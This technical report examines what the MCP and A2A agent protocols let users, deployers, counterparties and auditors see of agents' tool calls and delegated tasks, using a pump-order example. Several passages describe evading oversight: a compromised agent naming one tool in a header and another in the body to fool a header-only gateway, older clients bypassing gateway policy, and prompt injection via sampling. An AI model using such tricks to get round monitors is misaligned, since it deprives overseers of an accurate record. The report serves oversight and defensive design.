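# Observability in agent interoperability protocols: what MCP, A2A and agent telemetry standards let an overseer see

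## What do agent protocols carry, and who needs to see it?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses steps toward a goal that someone has set, and other software carries them out. Agents reach tools and hand work to one another through interoperability protocols, which are shared rules for the form and order of messages. Observability is how well someone can work out what a system did from the messages and records it produces. It matters because an agent may search a company's files, place an order or pass a job to another firm's agent while nobody is watching. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) and the Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A) are two open interoperability protocols with wide industry backing.

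### Two protocols and their division of labour

A language model on its own only produces text. As *MCP 2026 changes the rules* (Granados, 2026) describes, the model suggests a list of steps, and the user opens the calendar, finds the document and sends the email. The model doesn't receive the results, so it fills in missing information with guesses. In an agent, software around the model takes a structured request from it, runs the operation and returns the result, and the model then selects the next step. A request for a program to perform a named operation with given arguments is called a tool call.

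Before a common protocol existed, each pairing of an application with a tool needed its own code, so ten applications and fifty tools could need five hundred connectors. *Towards a Trustworthy and Governable Internet of Agentics* (Xiong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) calls this the N × M integration problem and treats MCP as a response to it. If all the applications and tools follow one protocol, sixty implementations are enough, one for each application and each tool. The AI company Anthropic released MCP in November 2024 with ready-made connections to Google Drive, Slack, GitHub and other common systems. Its *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* gives the same motive, that every new data source required a custom implementation.

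MCP has three roles. The host is the application that runs the model, such as Claude or ChatGPT. A server offers tools and data, and may run on the user's machine or a remote one. A client is a connector that the host creates to communicate with exactly one server, according to the specification's architecture page (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The Agentic AI Foundation (2025) counted more than 10,000 published servers by December 2025.

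A2A connects an agent to another agent. Google launched it in April 2025. *Announcing the Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)* (Surapaneni, Jha and colleagues, 2025) presented it as a complement to MCP that would let agents collaborate without reducing an agent to a "tool". A client agent formulates a task and a remote agent takes it on. The client finds the remote agent through its Agent Card, a public description of its skills and address. A task has a state, produces outputs and may take seconds or days, whereas a tool receives arguments and returns a result.

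*A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) follows the A2A specification in distinguishing the two protocols by purpose. MCP standardises how an agent uses a tool, and A2A standardises how one agent delegates work to another. The distinction is less clear in running systems. Ghumare notes that an agent that receives work over A2A will usually call MCP servers to complete it. A developer can also put an agent behind an MCP tool, so that the caller sees only the tool's name and its result.

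The Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts open-source projects, formed the Agentic AI Foundation in December 2025, and Anthropic contributed MCP to it. Google gave A2A to the Linux Foundation in June 2025, and A2A moved to the Agentic AI Foundation in August 2026, according to Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026).

### Five things to see

The Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026) describes an exchange over A2A as "structured, observable, and framework agnostic". How observable the exchange is depends on what a person wants to see and where they are observing from. An overseer is anyone entitled to check what an agent did, and may want to see five things: that an interaction took place, its metadata, its contents, the authority behind it and the reasoning that led to it.

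The easiest thing to establish is that an interaction took place. Both ends have this information as soon as a message arrives, and so does the operator of a gateway, a program through which an organisation routes its agents' traffic to check or record it. Everyone else depends on one of these parties to record the interaction and share the record. If nobody recorded it, an outsider cannot distinguish it from an interaction that never took place.

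Metadata covers who called, which operation they asked for, when, and whether it worked. Protocols carry much of this because software needs it to deliver messages. The announcement of the current MCP revision, Model Context Protocol (2026), includes a sample request in which an application called "my-app" calls a tool called "search". The tool's name is in the message header, so a gateway can count or refuse such calls without opening the body. In A2A, comparable metadata includes a task's identifier and its state, such as working, completed or rejected.

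The contents are whatever the parties send each other. In MCP's sample, the argument is a search for otters. In one of Ghumare's A2A samples, the client asks for a route from Mountain View to the San Francisco airport that avoids tolls. A protocol has to deliver the contents because the receiver needs them to do its work, but this does not ensure that anyone keeps them for an overseer. Companies also have a legitimate reason not to keep them, since they can include customers' names, prices and passwords.

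Authority is the permission under which the agent acted. Both protocols provide for credentials. MCP builds on OAuth, a standard by which a person lets one program act for them at another, and A2A's Agent Card specifies how a client must authenticate. A valid credential shows that the caller is allowed access, but it is much weaker evidence that a person wanted this particular purchase in this quantity, or that an agent several steps along is still acting within what the first person allowed. Xiong and colleagues make a similar point about MCP, that a tool's description specifies how to call the tool but does not guarantee that the call is authorised, safe in context or in line with company policy. The protocols could carry signed statements of who permitted what. However, every party along the delegation chain, the sequence in which authority passes from a person to an agent and on to further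 agents, would have to issue such statements and pass them on, which is difficult to arrange.

MCP and A2A messages normally leave out the model's reasoning, such as why it picked a particular tool or supplier. Neither protocol needs it, since a server can run a search without knowing why someone wants the results. In A2A the omission is also deliberate. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* lists "opaque execution" among its principles, meaning that agents can cooperate without having to share their thoughts, plans or tools. This has obvious commercial appeal for a firm that lets outsiders use its agent. Xiong and colleagues accept that appeal but note that opacity makes debugging, verification and the assignment of liability harder. A protocol could easily add a text field for reasoning, but the receiver could not check whether the text was related to how the sender's model reached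 its choice. An overseer who wants the reasoning therefore has to go to whoever runs the model, and the protocols help little with that.

### Who is looking

Surapaneni and colleagues illustrate A2A with a hiring example. A manager asks an agent to find candidates for a software job, and the agent asks other, specialised agents to source them. After the interviews, another agent helps with background checks. Several people could claim a right to inspect this process, and their needs differ enough that one record is unlikely to serve them all.

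The user is the manager, and mostly wants to see contents early and in readable form. Even a perfect log can't stop an agent from deleting a database if the user only reads it afterward. MCP lets a server interrupt a call to ask for confirmation or a missing detail before it goes on, so the user can still refuse. In the announcement of the 2026 revision, Inian Parameshwaran, head of product at Supabase, gives two uses for this: confirming the cost of a new project, and confirming a query that would delete data.

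The company that employs the manager is the deployer, the organisation that puts the agent to work, and it is responsible for all of its agents. Day to day, it needs metadata across thousands of calls to notice failures, costs and odd patterns. When something has gone wrong, it also needs contents and authority. It can see more than any other overseer because it controls the host and can route traffic through its own gateway. But it can't see what happens on another firm's machines, such as what the background-check agent does after it accepts the task.

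That firm, the other party, is also an overseer, though with a narrower claim. Before it releases anything about a candidate, it needs to know who is asking and on whose authority. It also has the contents of every request it receives and may use them for its own purposes. In the same MCP announcement, one product engineer welcomes the new revision because it makes it easier to show server operators how people use their tools. The first company would like to inspect the firm in turn, but the firm may have trade secrets and other clients to protect, so giving either of them more visibility exposes more of the other.

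An auditor or a regulator examines the agents' work afterwards and from outside. Suppose a labour regulator asks whether the agents treated applicants of different ages alike. No single exchange can answer that, so the regulator needs the contents of many cases in a form that allows comparison, probably some information about the reasoning, and grounds to believe that nobody has removed inconvenient entries. Because it took no part in the exchanges, it can see only what others chose or were required to keep. Xiong and colleagues expect that production use of A2A will need richer telemetry (data that software emits about its own operation) and fuller audit trails than the protocol currently guarantees. Auditors and regulators would be the overseers most affected by that gap.

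### Required, optional or left alone

In this report, a transparency hook is any field, message or rule whose purpose is to let an overseer see or reconstruct what agents do. Protocol writers can treat a hook in three ways. The current MCP revision has an example of each, though not every example began as an aid to oversight.

MCP now requires every request sent over its standard web connection to name its method in the headers, and a tool call must also name the tool there. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) adds that every request carries the protocol version and the client's capabilities. These changes were mainly meant to let ordinary web infrastructure route traffic, but they also help an overseer with a gateway.

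A protocol can define a transparency hook but leave its use optional, typically by making it an extension. *MCP Is Growing Up* (Jones, 2026) explains that client and server each advertise the extensions they support and use those they have in common, and that the connection can work without the rest. This is a sensible way to let features mature, but it also means that either side can prevent the hook from working by not implementing it.

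They can instead leave the matter to implementers, the developers who build products on the protocol. MCP's July 2026 revision deprecates the protocol's own logging feature, which will still work for at least a year but which new products should not adopt. It points developers to outside tools such as OpenTelemetry, a general standard for telemetry. Jones approves, arguing that observability belongs with the tools that teams already use to debug their systems. A2A's specification similarly leaves tracing and monitoring to "established enterprise practices". This may well be the best arrangement for a deployer with a capable engineering team, but it does little for a regulator, who has no assurance that any two companies have recorded the same things, or that they have recorded anything.

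Specifications use capitalized words to show how strict a rule is. The A2A specification takes the meanings of these words from RFC 2119, a 1997 internet standards memo by Scott Bradner. MUST marks an absolute requirement, and a program that breaks it does not conform. SHOULD marks a recommendation that a developer may set aside for good reason after weighing the consequences. MAY marks an option. In MCP, for example, a server that issues permissions SHOULD identify itself in its response, and the client MUST check that identity before continuing. In A2A, an agent that receives a message MAY open a task or simply reply. This choice matters somewhat to an overseer because a client can look up a task and its state later, while a simple reply leaves no task to look up.

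Even a requirement that a specification marks MUST can be enforced only if someone can detect a breach. Software can detect some breaches immediately. Ghumare reports, for example, that version 1.0 of the A2A software for developers raises an error if an agent sends a status update before the task it belongs to, which the previous version allowed. But if a specification required each company to keep its messages for a year, another company's software couldn't check, because messages would flow the same way whether or not the company complied.

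### The pump order

A single example will serve for the details of both protocols. A manager at a manufacturing company tells the company's purchasing agent to order 40 pumps. The agent first checks how many the company has in stock, then approaches a supplier. The supplier has an agent of its own, which works out a price and brings in a freight company to deliver. After the manager's instruction there are four hops:

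1. The purchasing agent calls the company's stock tool over MCP.
2. The purchasing agent asks the supplier's agent for a quote over A2A.
3. The supplier's agent calls the supplier's own pricing tool.
4. The supplier's agent hires the freight company's agent over A2A.

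## What can be seen of a tool call made through MCP?

The pump order starts with a stock check. The model in the purchasing agent picks a tool named `check_stock`, and the client inside the host sends a request to the server that offers it. Under the 2026-07-28 revision, and leaving aside a few routine headers and the agent's access token, the message could look like this:

```
POST /mcp HTTP/1.1
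Mcp-Name: check_stock
Mcp-Method: tools/call
Mcp-Param-Site: leeds
MCP-Protocol-Version: 2026-07-28

{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 7,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "check_stock",
    "arguments": { "item": "pump-P40", "site": "leeds" },
    "_meta": {
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/protocolVersion": "2026-07-28",
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientInfo": {
        "name": "PurchasingAgent", "version": "3.1"
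      },
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientCapabilities": {}
    }
  }
}
```

The lines at the top are HTTP headers, short labels sent before the content of a web request. The part in braces is the body. It uses JSON, a text format made of named fields, and follows JSON-RPC, a general convention for asking another program to do something.

### The fields of the request and the result

In the body, `method` gives the kind of operation. `tools/call` runs a tool, while other methods list the available tools or fetch a document. `name` identifies the tool and `arguments` holds its inputs, here an item and a site. The server's author decides which inputs a tool accepts, and therefore how much an agent must reveal to use it. A stock check needs very little, but a tool that drafts a letter to a supplier might need the whole history of the negotiation.

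The `id` lets the client match a result to its request. An overseer can't rely on it alone to identify a request, because Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) forbids a sender to reuse an id only while the earlier request is unanswered. The agent could send another request numbered 7 an hour later.

The `_meta` block holds facts about the message. Each request must include the protocol version and the client's capabilities (the optional features it supports), and a server must reject a request that lacks either. Clients SHOULD also give their name and version in `clientInfo` unless configured not to, and servers SHOULD identify themselves in the same way in each result. In the previous revision, the client gave this information once, in the handshake that opened the connection. *Supporting protocol revision 2026-07-28*, Model Context Protocol's documentation for TypeScript developers,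 describes `clientInfo` as "demoted to SHOULD".

The protocol does not verify either name. Model Context Protocol describes them as intended for display, logging and debugging, and advises against relying on them for security decisions. Anyone can write a client named PurchasingAgent, so the access token is better evidence of who called. None of the keys that MCP reserves in `_meta` identifies the manager who wanted the pumps, the model that chose the tool or the instructions it was following. Some of the keys can carry trace context, the identifiers that link records from different programs.

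If the call succeeds, the server returns a result with the same `id`, a `resultType` of "complete" and some content, such as a line of text reporting 12 pumps at Leeds. A tool can also return structured data, which must conform to the output schema if the tool's definition includes one. The client can then check that the quantity is a number, but not that it is correct or that the server consulted the warehouse database rather than last week's copy.

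Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) describes two ways a tool call can fail. An unknown tool or a malformed request produces a protocol error with a numeric code. A failure inside the tool, such as one caused by a nonexistent item number, produces an ordinary result with the field `isError` set to true. An overseer who counts only protocol errors will therefore miss calls that failed inside the tool.

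Tool names should be unique within one server, but two servers may each offer a tool called `search`, and the names that servers give themselves need not be unique either. A usable log entry therefore has to include the server's address. It may also need the list of tools at the time of the call, because servers can change their tools and Model Context Protocol lets a server vary the list according to the caller's permissions. If an agent reserved stock when it should only have checked it, an auditor would want to know whether the list the model received included a read-only tool, but the record of the call does not contain that list.

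### Who sees which part

The host has the fullest view of the agent's side because it holds the manager's instruction, the model's output, the request and the result. The server receives the request, and its operator can see the steps that produce the result, but their only information about the manager's purpose is what the agent puts in the arguments. A gateway's view depends on whether it reads only the headers or the bodies as well.

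| Part of the stock check | Host | Server | Gateway reading headers only | Gateway reading whole messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method and tool name | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Arguments | Yes | Yes | Only those the server's author has marked | Yes |
| Result | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Manager's instruction and the model's other output | Yes | No, unless repeated in the arguments | No | No, unless repeated in the arguments |
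| Steps the server takes to produce the answer | No | Yes | No | No |

The table has no column for an outside auditor because MCP has no message that lets an auditor ask a host or server for its past calls. If the company hands over only the gateway's header log, the auditor can count the stock checks but cannot see their results.

The two gateway columns apply only when the client reaches the server over HTTP. If `check_stock` is a program on the same machine as the host, the host starts it and exchanges messages with it through the program's standard input and output, an arrangement called stdio. A network gateway can't read these messages because they don't cross the network, and they have no HTTP headers. The deployer then depends on the host's records or on monitoring software on that machine. This exception is fairly large because developers often run MCP servers locally, where an agent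 may have direct access to someone's files.

### Why the tool's name is in a header

Before the July 2026 revision, the tool's name appeared only in the body. According to the proposal that introduced the new headers, which Model Context Protocol keeps as a historical record, load balancers, which spread requests over several machines, had to parse the JSON body to route a request, and monitoring tools had "limited visibility into MCP traffic patterns". *A platform team's guide to MCP 7-28* (Körbächer, 2026) gives the example of a security team that wants no more than ten database queries per customer per minute, and none in a certain region from test machines. In most cases Körbächer had seen, nobody wrote such rules, because enforcing them meant inspecting bodies. With the headers, a gateway can apply such rules by comparing a few short strings.

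Every tool call must now show its method and tool in two headers, `Mcp-Method` and `Mcp-Name`. Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026) also requires `Mcp-Name` when the client reads a resource (a document or other data that the server offers) or fetches a prompt template. The server's author can choose to expose arguments too, by marking inputs in the tool's definition. Clients must then copy the value of each marked input into a header whose name begins with `Mcp-Param-`. In the stock check, the author has marked `site` but not `item`. Only text, whole numbers and true-or-false values can be marked, and authors SHOULD NOT mark passwords or personal data, because every intermediary on the route can read the headers. A deployer who wants to see item numbers sent to a vendor's tool has to persuade the vendor to mark `item` or read the numbers in the request bodies.

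The headers make monitoring easier more than they widen access. Ordinary web encryption covers headers as well as bodies, so a gateway has to sit where the deployer or the server's operator decrypts the traffic, and anyone in that position could already read the tool's name in the body. With the headers, the gateway doesn't have to parse the body to find the name, which at thousands of calls a minute can determine whether an organisation monitors the traffic at all.

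When the tool name is copied into a header, the two copies can disagree. Suppose a compromised agent puts `check_stock` in the header and `delete_item` in the body. A gateway that reads only headers lets the request through and records a stock check, but the server acts on the body and deletes the item. To prevent this, MCP requires any server that processes the body to compare the two names and reject a mismatch with a `HeaderMismatch` error. The proposal warns that a client could misrepresent an operation in this way to get around a security policy, and it extends the requirement to any intermediary that processes the body.

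However, the server makes the comparison only after the gateway has passed the request on, which is too late to help a gateway that reads only headers with its own log. If the gateway records requests and ignores responses, its log will show a stock check that the server refused. The log's accuracy also depends on the server making the comparison. That is reasonable to assume for the company's own stock tool, but with an outside server the deployer relies on another firm's software to keep its gateway log accurate.

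Older software leaves another gap. A client that follows the November 2025 revision can add the new headers, but a server following that revision doesn't have to check that they match the body. The proposal therefore recommends that gateways enforcing policy on headers check the protocol version and reject older requests. Körbächer warns that without this check an older client bypasses the gateway's policy, and suggests rejecting such traffic or sending it to a gateway that reads bodies. The gap may last for some time, because in the current TypeScript development kit, clients and servers that a developer constructs by hand still use the 2025 protocol unless the developer opts in to the new one.

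Clients encode characters outside the basic Latin set before putting them in a header, so a rule about a site called São Paulo will match nothing, without raising an error, unless the gateway decodes the value first. Headers also don't show how the call turned out. A failure inside the tool returns as an ordinary result, so a gateway that never reads message bodies may count a failed stock check as a success.

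### The Logging feature and its deprecation

A request and its result leave out what the server did in between. MCP's Logging feature lets a server send some of that to the client. Each log message has one of eight severity levels, from `debug` to `emergency`, and can carry any data the server's author chooses, along with the name of the component that produced it. The stock server might log a warning that it could not reach the warehouse database and had answered from yesterday's copy, which a manager about to order 40 pumps would want to know.

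Model Context Protocol describes an older design in which a client could send a `logging/setLevel` request to choose the minimum severity of the log messages it received. The July 2026 revision removed that request, and the client now has to name a level in the `_meta` block of every call for which it wants messages. Under Model Context Protocol's *Logging* (2026), the server must not send messages for a call that names no level, and MAY send them for a call that does. According to Model Context Protocol's *Logging* documentation for PHP developers, servers built with the PHP kit previously sent warnings and anything more serious by default, but under the new rules a client that does not ask for messages receives none.

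The new arrangement helps an overseer somewhat. The server can deliver log messages only on the response to the call that asked for them, so the client knows which call each message belongs to. The older design did not guarantee this, because a server could also send messages on a separate stream.

Logging was not an audit record in either form. An audit record has to be complete enough that a missing entry is suspicious, but a missing log message is normal because the server determines what to report and may send nothing even when the client requests messages. Clients MAY keep the messages but are not required to. The specification also bars credentials, personal information and internal details that could help an attacker. These rules are sensible for debugging output, but they would prevent a log message from naming the job applicant whose file an agent had opened, which is one of the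 first things an investigator would ask about.

In the proposal *Deprecate Roots, Sampling, and Logging* (SEP-2577), Van Gent (2026) argues for retiring MCP's logging feature. He says that servers already have mature ways to log, namely OpenTelemetry and stderr, the separate output stream on which programs write diagnostics. He also says that the feature adds too little value to justify its complexity, because every client and server has to deal with the extra message types and severity levels. According to Model Context Protocol's *Deprecated Features*, the feature is eligible for removal in the first revision released on or after 28 July 2027, although the maintainers may keep it longer.

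Both are developers' reasons, and how well they hold for an overseer depends on who runs the server. In the pump order, the manufacturing company runs the stock server, so its engineers can read the server's stderr output or collect its telemetry directly. This is arguably an improvement, because MCP's log messages went to the client, which is part of the agent under supervision, and a faulty or compromised host could have dropped them. Telemetry sent straight from the server to the company's monitoring system bypasses the host.

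If a software vendor runs the stock tool on its own machines, the overlap argument is much weaker. The stderr output stays with the vendor, and the telemetry goes wherever the vendor sends it. mcpkit's *SEP-2577 Deprecations*, a guide for users of an independent MCP library, says that operators will read the logs and that showing them inside the host is left to each application. Model Context Protocol's *Deprecated features*, part of the documentation for Python developers, says of protocol logging, "Nothing in-protocol replaces it." A customer can still negotiate access to the vendor's telemetry, but a client that connects to an unfamiliar server will no longer have a standard way to find out what is happening inside it.

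It is hard to tell how much customers lose in practice, because Van Gent cites low adoption for the other two features in his proposal but gives no usage figures for Logging. A vendor with something to hide could always stay silent, and an honest one can still put the warning about yesterday's copy in the text of the result, where the model will read it. His complexity argument seems sound for auditors, since the feature offered them so little. It is less convincing for users, because clients could show them the messages on screen, a use the proposal does not discuss. He considered turning the deprecated features into optional extensions but rejected the idea because adding that logic to existing development kits, across several protocol versions, would be complex and error-prone.

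### Sessions, sampling and questions to the user

Three other changes in the July 2026 revision affect what an overseer can piece together, though their authors made them mostly for other reasons.

The first is the removal of sessions. In the November 2025 revision, according to Model Context Protocol's post on the release candidate, a client opened with a handshake and the server replied with a session identifier, which every later request had to carry. The identifier tied the client to one machine, which made large services awkward to run. But it also let a gateway group the stock check with the 15 other calls that the agent made to that server in the same session, without knowing their contents. Each request is now self-contained, and since request ids can repeat, nothing required in the message links one call to the next.

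The old session label had serious limits. Servers did not have to assign a session, according to the draft of Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP*. Each session covered a single server, so the label could not connect the stock check to the A2A message that followed. A client could also mix unrelated jobs in one session. An advantage of the new design is that each request carries the client's capabilities and usually its name. In the November 2025 revision, both were sent in the handshake, so an investigator who had captured only a later request would not have had them.

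When calls depend on one another, servers now issue an explicit handle. For example, a tool that opens a shopping basket returns a basket number, which the model includes in later calls. Körbächer prefers this to the session, which was "hidden in the transport", because an organisation can validate, authorise and audit the handle. These are advantages, but a handle exists only where the tool's author needed one, and a tool that checks stock doesn't need one. The handle is also normally sent in the message body. To link calls in general, the overseer has to rely on trace context, which is optional, or on the access token, which many unrelated calls may share.

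Without sessions, any of a server's machines can now handle any request, so the operator has to gather logs from all of them to see consecutive calls by one agent. The revision that removed sessions also ended the ability to resume a broken response. The protocol now requires the client to send the request again with a new id, so one intended stock check may appear in the records as two. This hardly matters for a stock check, but if the tool places orders, an overseer would need the server's records to find out whether the first attempt went through.

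Sampling, which the revision deprecates, let a server use the client's model. The stock server, for example, might need a language model to work out which part number "pump for the cooling line" refers to. With sampling, it sends its prompt to the client, and the host can show the prompt to the user, choose the model and record the exchange. Van Gent notes that implementing sampling properly required human approval and logic for choosing a model, and that few clients had implemented it. He recommends that servers call a model provider directly instead.

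The client can therefore no longer observe these model calls, though this is an inference from the design and the proposal does not discuss it. The host sends a stock check and gets an answer, but it cannot tell whether a model produced part of that answer, which model it was, or whether the prompt contained the company's data. A deployer that has approved one model provider may unknowingly be sending text to another through the stock tool.

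The practical effect is probably modest for now, because few clients supported sampling and servers could always call a provider themselves. Although deprecated, sampling also still works in a new form, since a server can embed the request in a reply that asks for more input. Van Gent argues that sampling exposes clients to prompt injection, in which planted text redirects a model, and to the theft of data through the client. A deployer who gives up visibility of a server's prompts therefore also removes one way for that server to manipulate the deployer's model.

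The July 2026 revision changes how servers ask the user questions, mostly in ways that help the overseer. It requires servers to ask only while they are working on a request from the client, which earlier revisions recommended but did not require. For example, the stock server might interrupt the call to ask whether to count pumps that another department has reserved. It now sends the question in its reply to the tool call, with a `resultType` of "input_required", rather than in a separate message. The host then asks the manager, and the client repeats the call with the answer attached.

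Every such question therefore belongs to a call that the user or the agent started, and anyone who keeps whole messages has the call, the question and the answer together. That would help to settle a dispute about what the manager agreed to. But the repeated call must carry a new id, so a gateway that reads only the headers receives two requests for `check_stock` with no sign that the second continues the first. The server can attach a piece of text, called `requestState`, that the client must send back, but this text is in the body and only the server needs to be able to interpret it.

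### Whose job it is to keep a record

On the current tools page, the only instruction to keep an audit record applies to clients, which SHOULD "Log tool usage for audit purposes". Clients SHOULD also show users a tool's inputs before calling the server, to prevent malicious or accidental data leaks, and ask for confirmation before sensitive operations. This advice, including its SHOULD level, is unchanged from the previous revision (Model Context Protocol, 2025), even though Logging has since been deprecated.

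The same part of the page gives servers firmer duties. They MUST validate inputs, control access, limit the rate of calls and clean up their outputs, but these duties do not include keeping a log. Under a more general warning, there SHOULD always be a human who can refuse a tool call, though the protocol does not specify the design of the user interface. A host can run `check_stock` without showing the manager anything, keep no record of it, and still conform to MCP, provided its developers had a considered reason for not following the advice.

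The advice also doesn't specify what a log entry should contain, how long a company should keep it or who may read it. A host could log tool usage by storing just the tool's name and the time, or by storing the full arguments and results. The manufacturing company can decide these things itself, because it chooses the host and runs both the gateway and the stock server. The main difficulty is that someone has to think to turn the recording on before the order goes wrong.

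## What can be seen of work handed to another agent through A2A?

After the stock check, the purchasing agent needs a price for 40 pumps and asks the supplier's agent for a quote. A2A 1.0 defines three standard message formats. In the one called HTTP+JSON, and again leaving out the access token, the request could look like this:

```
POST /message:send HTTP/1.1
Host: agent.supplier.example
Content-Type: application/a2a+json
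A2A-Version: 1.0

{
  "message": {
    "messageId": "msg-81",
    "role": "ROLE_USER",
    "parts": [
      { "text": "Please quote for 40 P40 pumps, delivered to Leeds by 30 October." }
    ]
  }
}
```

A gateway that reads only the top lines of a request can see less here than in an MCP tool call. It can detect that the agent sent a message to this supplier, but not what the agent asked for. In A2A's JSON-RPC format, the name of the operation is also in the body rather than the top lines. Even the body has no field for the requested skill, because the request is in ordinary language. If the company wants to let its agent ask for quotes but not place orders, its gateway has to interpret the text.

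The `role` field can also mislead a reader of stored messages. A2A labels everything the client sends `ROLE_USER` and everything the remote agent sends `ROLE_AGENT`. The client is a program, so `ROLE_USER` doesn't show that a person wrote the request.

### The Agent Card and the task

The purchasing agent reads the supplier's Agent Card before it sends anything. Under the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification*, a card must include the agent's name, description, version, addresses, capabilities and skills. The name of the company behind the agent is optional, and so is a digital signature, though clients SHOULD verify at least one signature before they trust a card. A valid signature shows who published the card and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the agent has the skills the card lists.

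The card has no field for the model that runs the agent, the tools it uses or the other companies it relies on. The specification also advises against putting internal implementation details in it. A supplier can offer a fuller card to clients that have logged in, which may add skills or usage limits. A2A has no operation for fetching a past version of either card, so an auditor who wants to know what the supplier's agent advertised on the day of the quote needs a saved copy.

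Suppose that the supplier's agent opens a task rather than sending a simple message. By default the reply arrives only when the task has ended or needs something from the client, and here it could contain:

```
{
  "task": {
    "id": "task-5520",
    "contextId": "ctx-310",
    "status": {
      "state": "TASK_STATE_COMPLETED",
      "timestamp": "2026-10-05T09:41:07Z"
    },
    "artifacts": [
      {
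        "artifactId": "quote-1",
        "name": "Quote",
        "parts": [
          {
            "data": { "item": "pump-P40", "quantity": 40,
                      "total": 18400, "currency": "GBP" },
            "mediaType": "application/json"
          }
        ]
      }
    ]
  }
}
```

The `id` identifies this task. The supplier's agent must make it unique, so it is a better reference than MCP's request number, which can be reused. The `contextId` groups related tasks. If the buyer later asks for a cheaper quote in the same conversation, an overseer can use the `contextId` to find both tasks. The artifact is the task's output, in this case the price.

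The buyer learns about progress mainly from the task's `state`. A task can be submitted, working, completed, failed, cancelled or rejected, or it can pause because the agent needs more input or an authorisation. "Completed" means the agent has finished, whether or not anyone has checked the quote. Everything the supplier's agent does between accepting the job and finishing it falls under "working". The agent can attach a line of text to a status, such as "Checking delivery dates", but it chooses whether to do so and what to write.

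### History, notifications and lists of tasks

A task can also include a history of messages between the two agents, but the remote agent decides which messages go into it. It may leave out passing updates and anything the agents exchanged before the task existed. It may also return fewer messages than the client requests. The specification forbids clients from relying on the history being complete unless the two parties have separately agreed that it will be. Suppose the supplier's agent asked whether a later delivery date would do and the purchasing agent accepted. The supplier's history may not contain that exchange, so a buyer that wants proof of it should keep its own copies of the messages.

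Notifications are more useful to a deployer. If the supplier's agent supports them, the client can register a web address, and the supplier's agent posts updates on the task to it. The address doesn't have to belong to the purchasing agent, so the manufacturing company could register its own monitoring system and receive the updates directly. This is an inference from the design, and the specification doesn't present notifications as an oversight measure. The supplier's agent must try to deliver each notification at least once but may give up after repeated failures. The purchasing agent, or the software around it, also has to register the address and could later delete it.

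Several programs can also watch one task live if the remote agent supports streaming. Each receives the same events in the same order, which *What's New in A2A Protocol v1.0* lists as a clarification in that version. The specification mentions colleagues monitoring a long task and dashboards displaying it. A stream can't be opened after the task has ended, so it is useful for live monitoring but not for a later audit.

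The auditor could instead list past tasks. Any authenticated client can request a list, filter it by state, conversation or date, and receive up to 100 tasks at a time. The server must return only the tasks that the client is allowed to see, and the supplier decides which those are. If the supplier lets the whole buying company share access, a compliance officer with a login could list every quote that any of the company's agents requested. If the supplier limits each agent to its own tasks, the officer would need that agent's credentials. The protocol defines no separate role for an outside auditor or a regulator. The list also omits artifacts unless the client asks for them, so an export made without that request would leave out the prices.

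An auditor who looks up `task-5520` in the supplier's system and gets "not found" can't tell whether the supplier deleted the task or the login lacks permission to see it. The specification sets no minimum time for keeping tasks, and servers may purge them. It also advises servers to give the same error for a task that doesn't exist and for one that the client isn't allowed to see, because a different error would reveal that the hidden task exists.

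Version 1.0 of A2A renamed the main operations, according to the Agentic AI Foundation. For example, `message/send` became `SendMessage`, so a search of logs from both 2025 and 2026 has to include both names.

### The pricing tool and the freight company

While the task was "working", the supplier's agent called a pricing tool and hired a freight company's agent. Neither step appears in anything the buyer received. A2A has no standard field for a remote agent to report its tool calls. The freight job is a separate A2A task with its own identifier, and the supplier's agent is its client. The purchasing agent can't look up the freight task because it has neither the identifier nor a login at the freight company.

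| Part of the order | Buyer's agent | Supplier's agent | Freight company's agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request for a quote | Yes | Yes | Only what the supplier repeats |
| State of the quote task | Yes | Yes | No |
| Call to the pricing tool | No | Yes | No |
| Request to the freight company | No | Yes | Yes |
| Steps the freight company takes | No | No | Yes |
| Finished quote | Yes | Yes | No |

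The freight company also sees only part of the work. It knows that the supplier wants pumps taken to Leeds, but A2A doesn't identify who asked the supplier. Only the supplier can connect the two tasks, and A2A doesn't require it to record the connection.

If the freight company needs permission, its agent can pause the task and explain what authorisation it needs. The supplier's agent can then pause its own task and pass the request to the buyer. But the freight company's agent may instead contact a person directly, or the supplier's agent may have the authority to approve the request itself. In either case, the buyer again sees only "working".

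### The dispute over opaque execution

These gaps follow from A2A's principle of opaque execution. The project's page for *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol* says it is for "opaque agentic applications". Agentic AI Foundation treats this opacity as the essential difference from MCP, because the caller gets a card, a task identifier and a series of states, but not the other agent's tools, memory, model or plan.

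The specification states the principle in a sentence, but the reasons for it are fairly easy to infer. The supplier has trade secrets to protect. A call to its pricing tool might include what each pump costs to make and the lowest price its sales staff will accept, and a buyer who saw those figures would offer exactly that price. A competitor could pose as a buyer, request a few hundred quotes and work out the whole pricing method. Disclosure is also a security risk, because an attacker could learn from the names and inputs of internal tools which systems exist and how to address them.

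Opacity also lets the supplier replace the pricing tool with another model, a spreadsheet or an employee without breaking the buyer's software, which never depended on how the supplier arrived at a price. This freedom matters a lot for a protocol meant to connect agents that different companies have built with different software. If A2A required every agent to report its plan, it would first need a definition of a plan that suited all of them.

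The objection is that a caller can't diagnose or audit work it can't see. Suppose the quote is a third higher than last month's. The price of steel may have risen, the supplier's agent may have asked its pricing tool for 400 pumps, or the freight company may be charging for overnight delivery. The buyer sees only the total, so it can't tell which. tRPC Group, which publishes a framework for building agents, accepts that tool calls and reasoning steps fall outside A2A's scope. But it reports that some users want to see a remote agent's execution path for debugging, auditing or closer coordination.

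A defender of opacity can reply that companies have always bought from suppliers whose internal systems they couldn't inspect. Buyers compare quotes, check the goods on arrival and negotiate a right to audit where the stakes justify it. This seems a good answer for goods such as pumps, but it is weaker where the caller can't easily check the result, as with an agent that runs background checks on job applicants. The employer receives a report but can't tell which databases the agent searched or whether it confused two people with the same name. The applicant, whom a mistake would hurt, is not a party to the contract.

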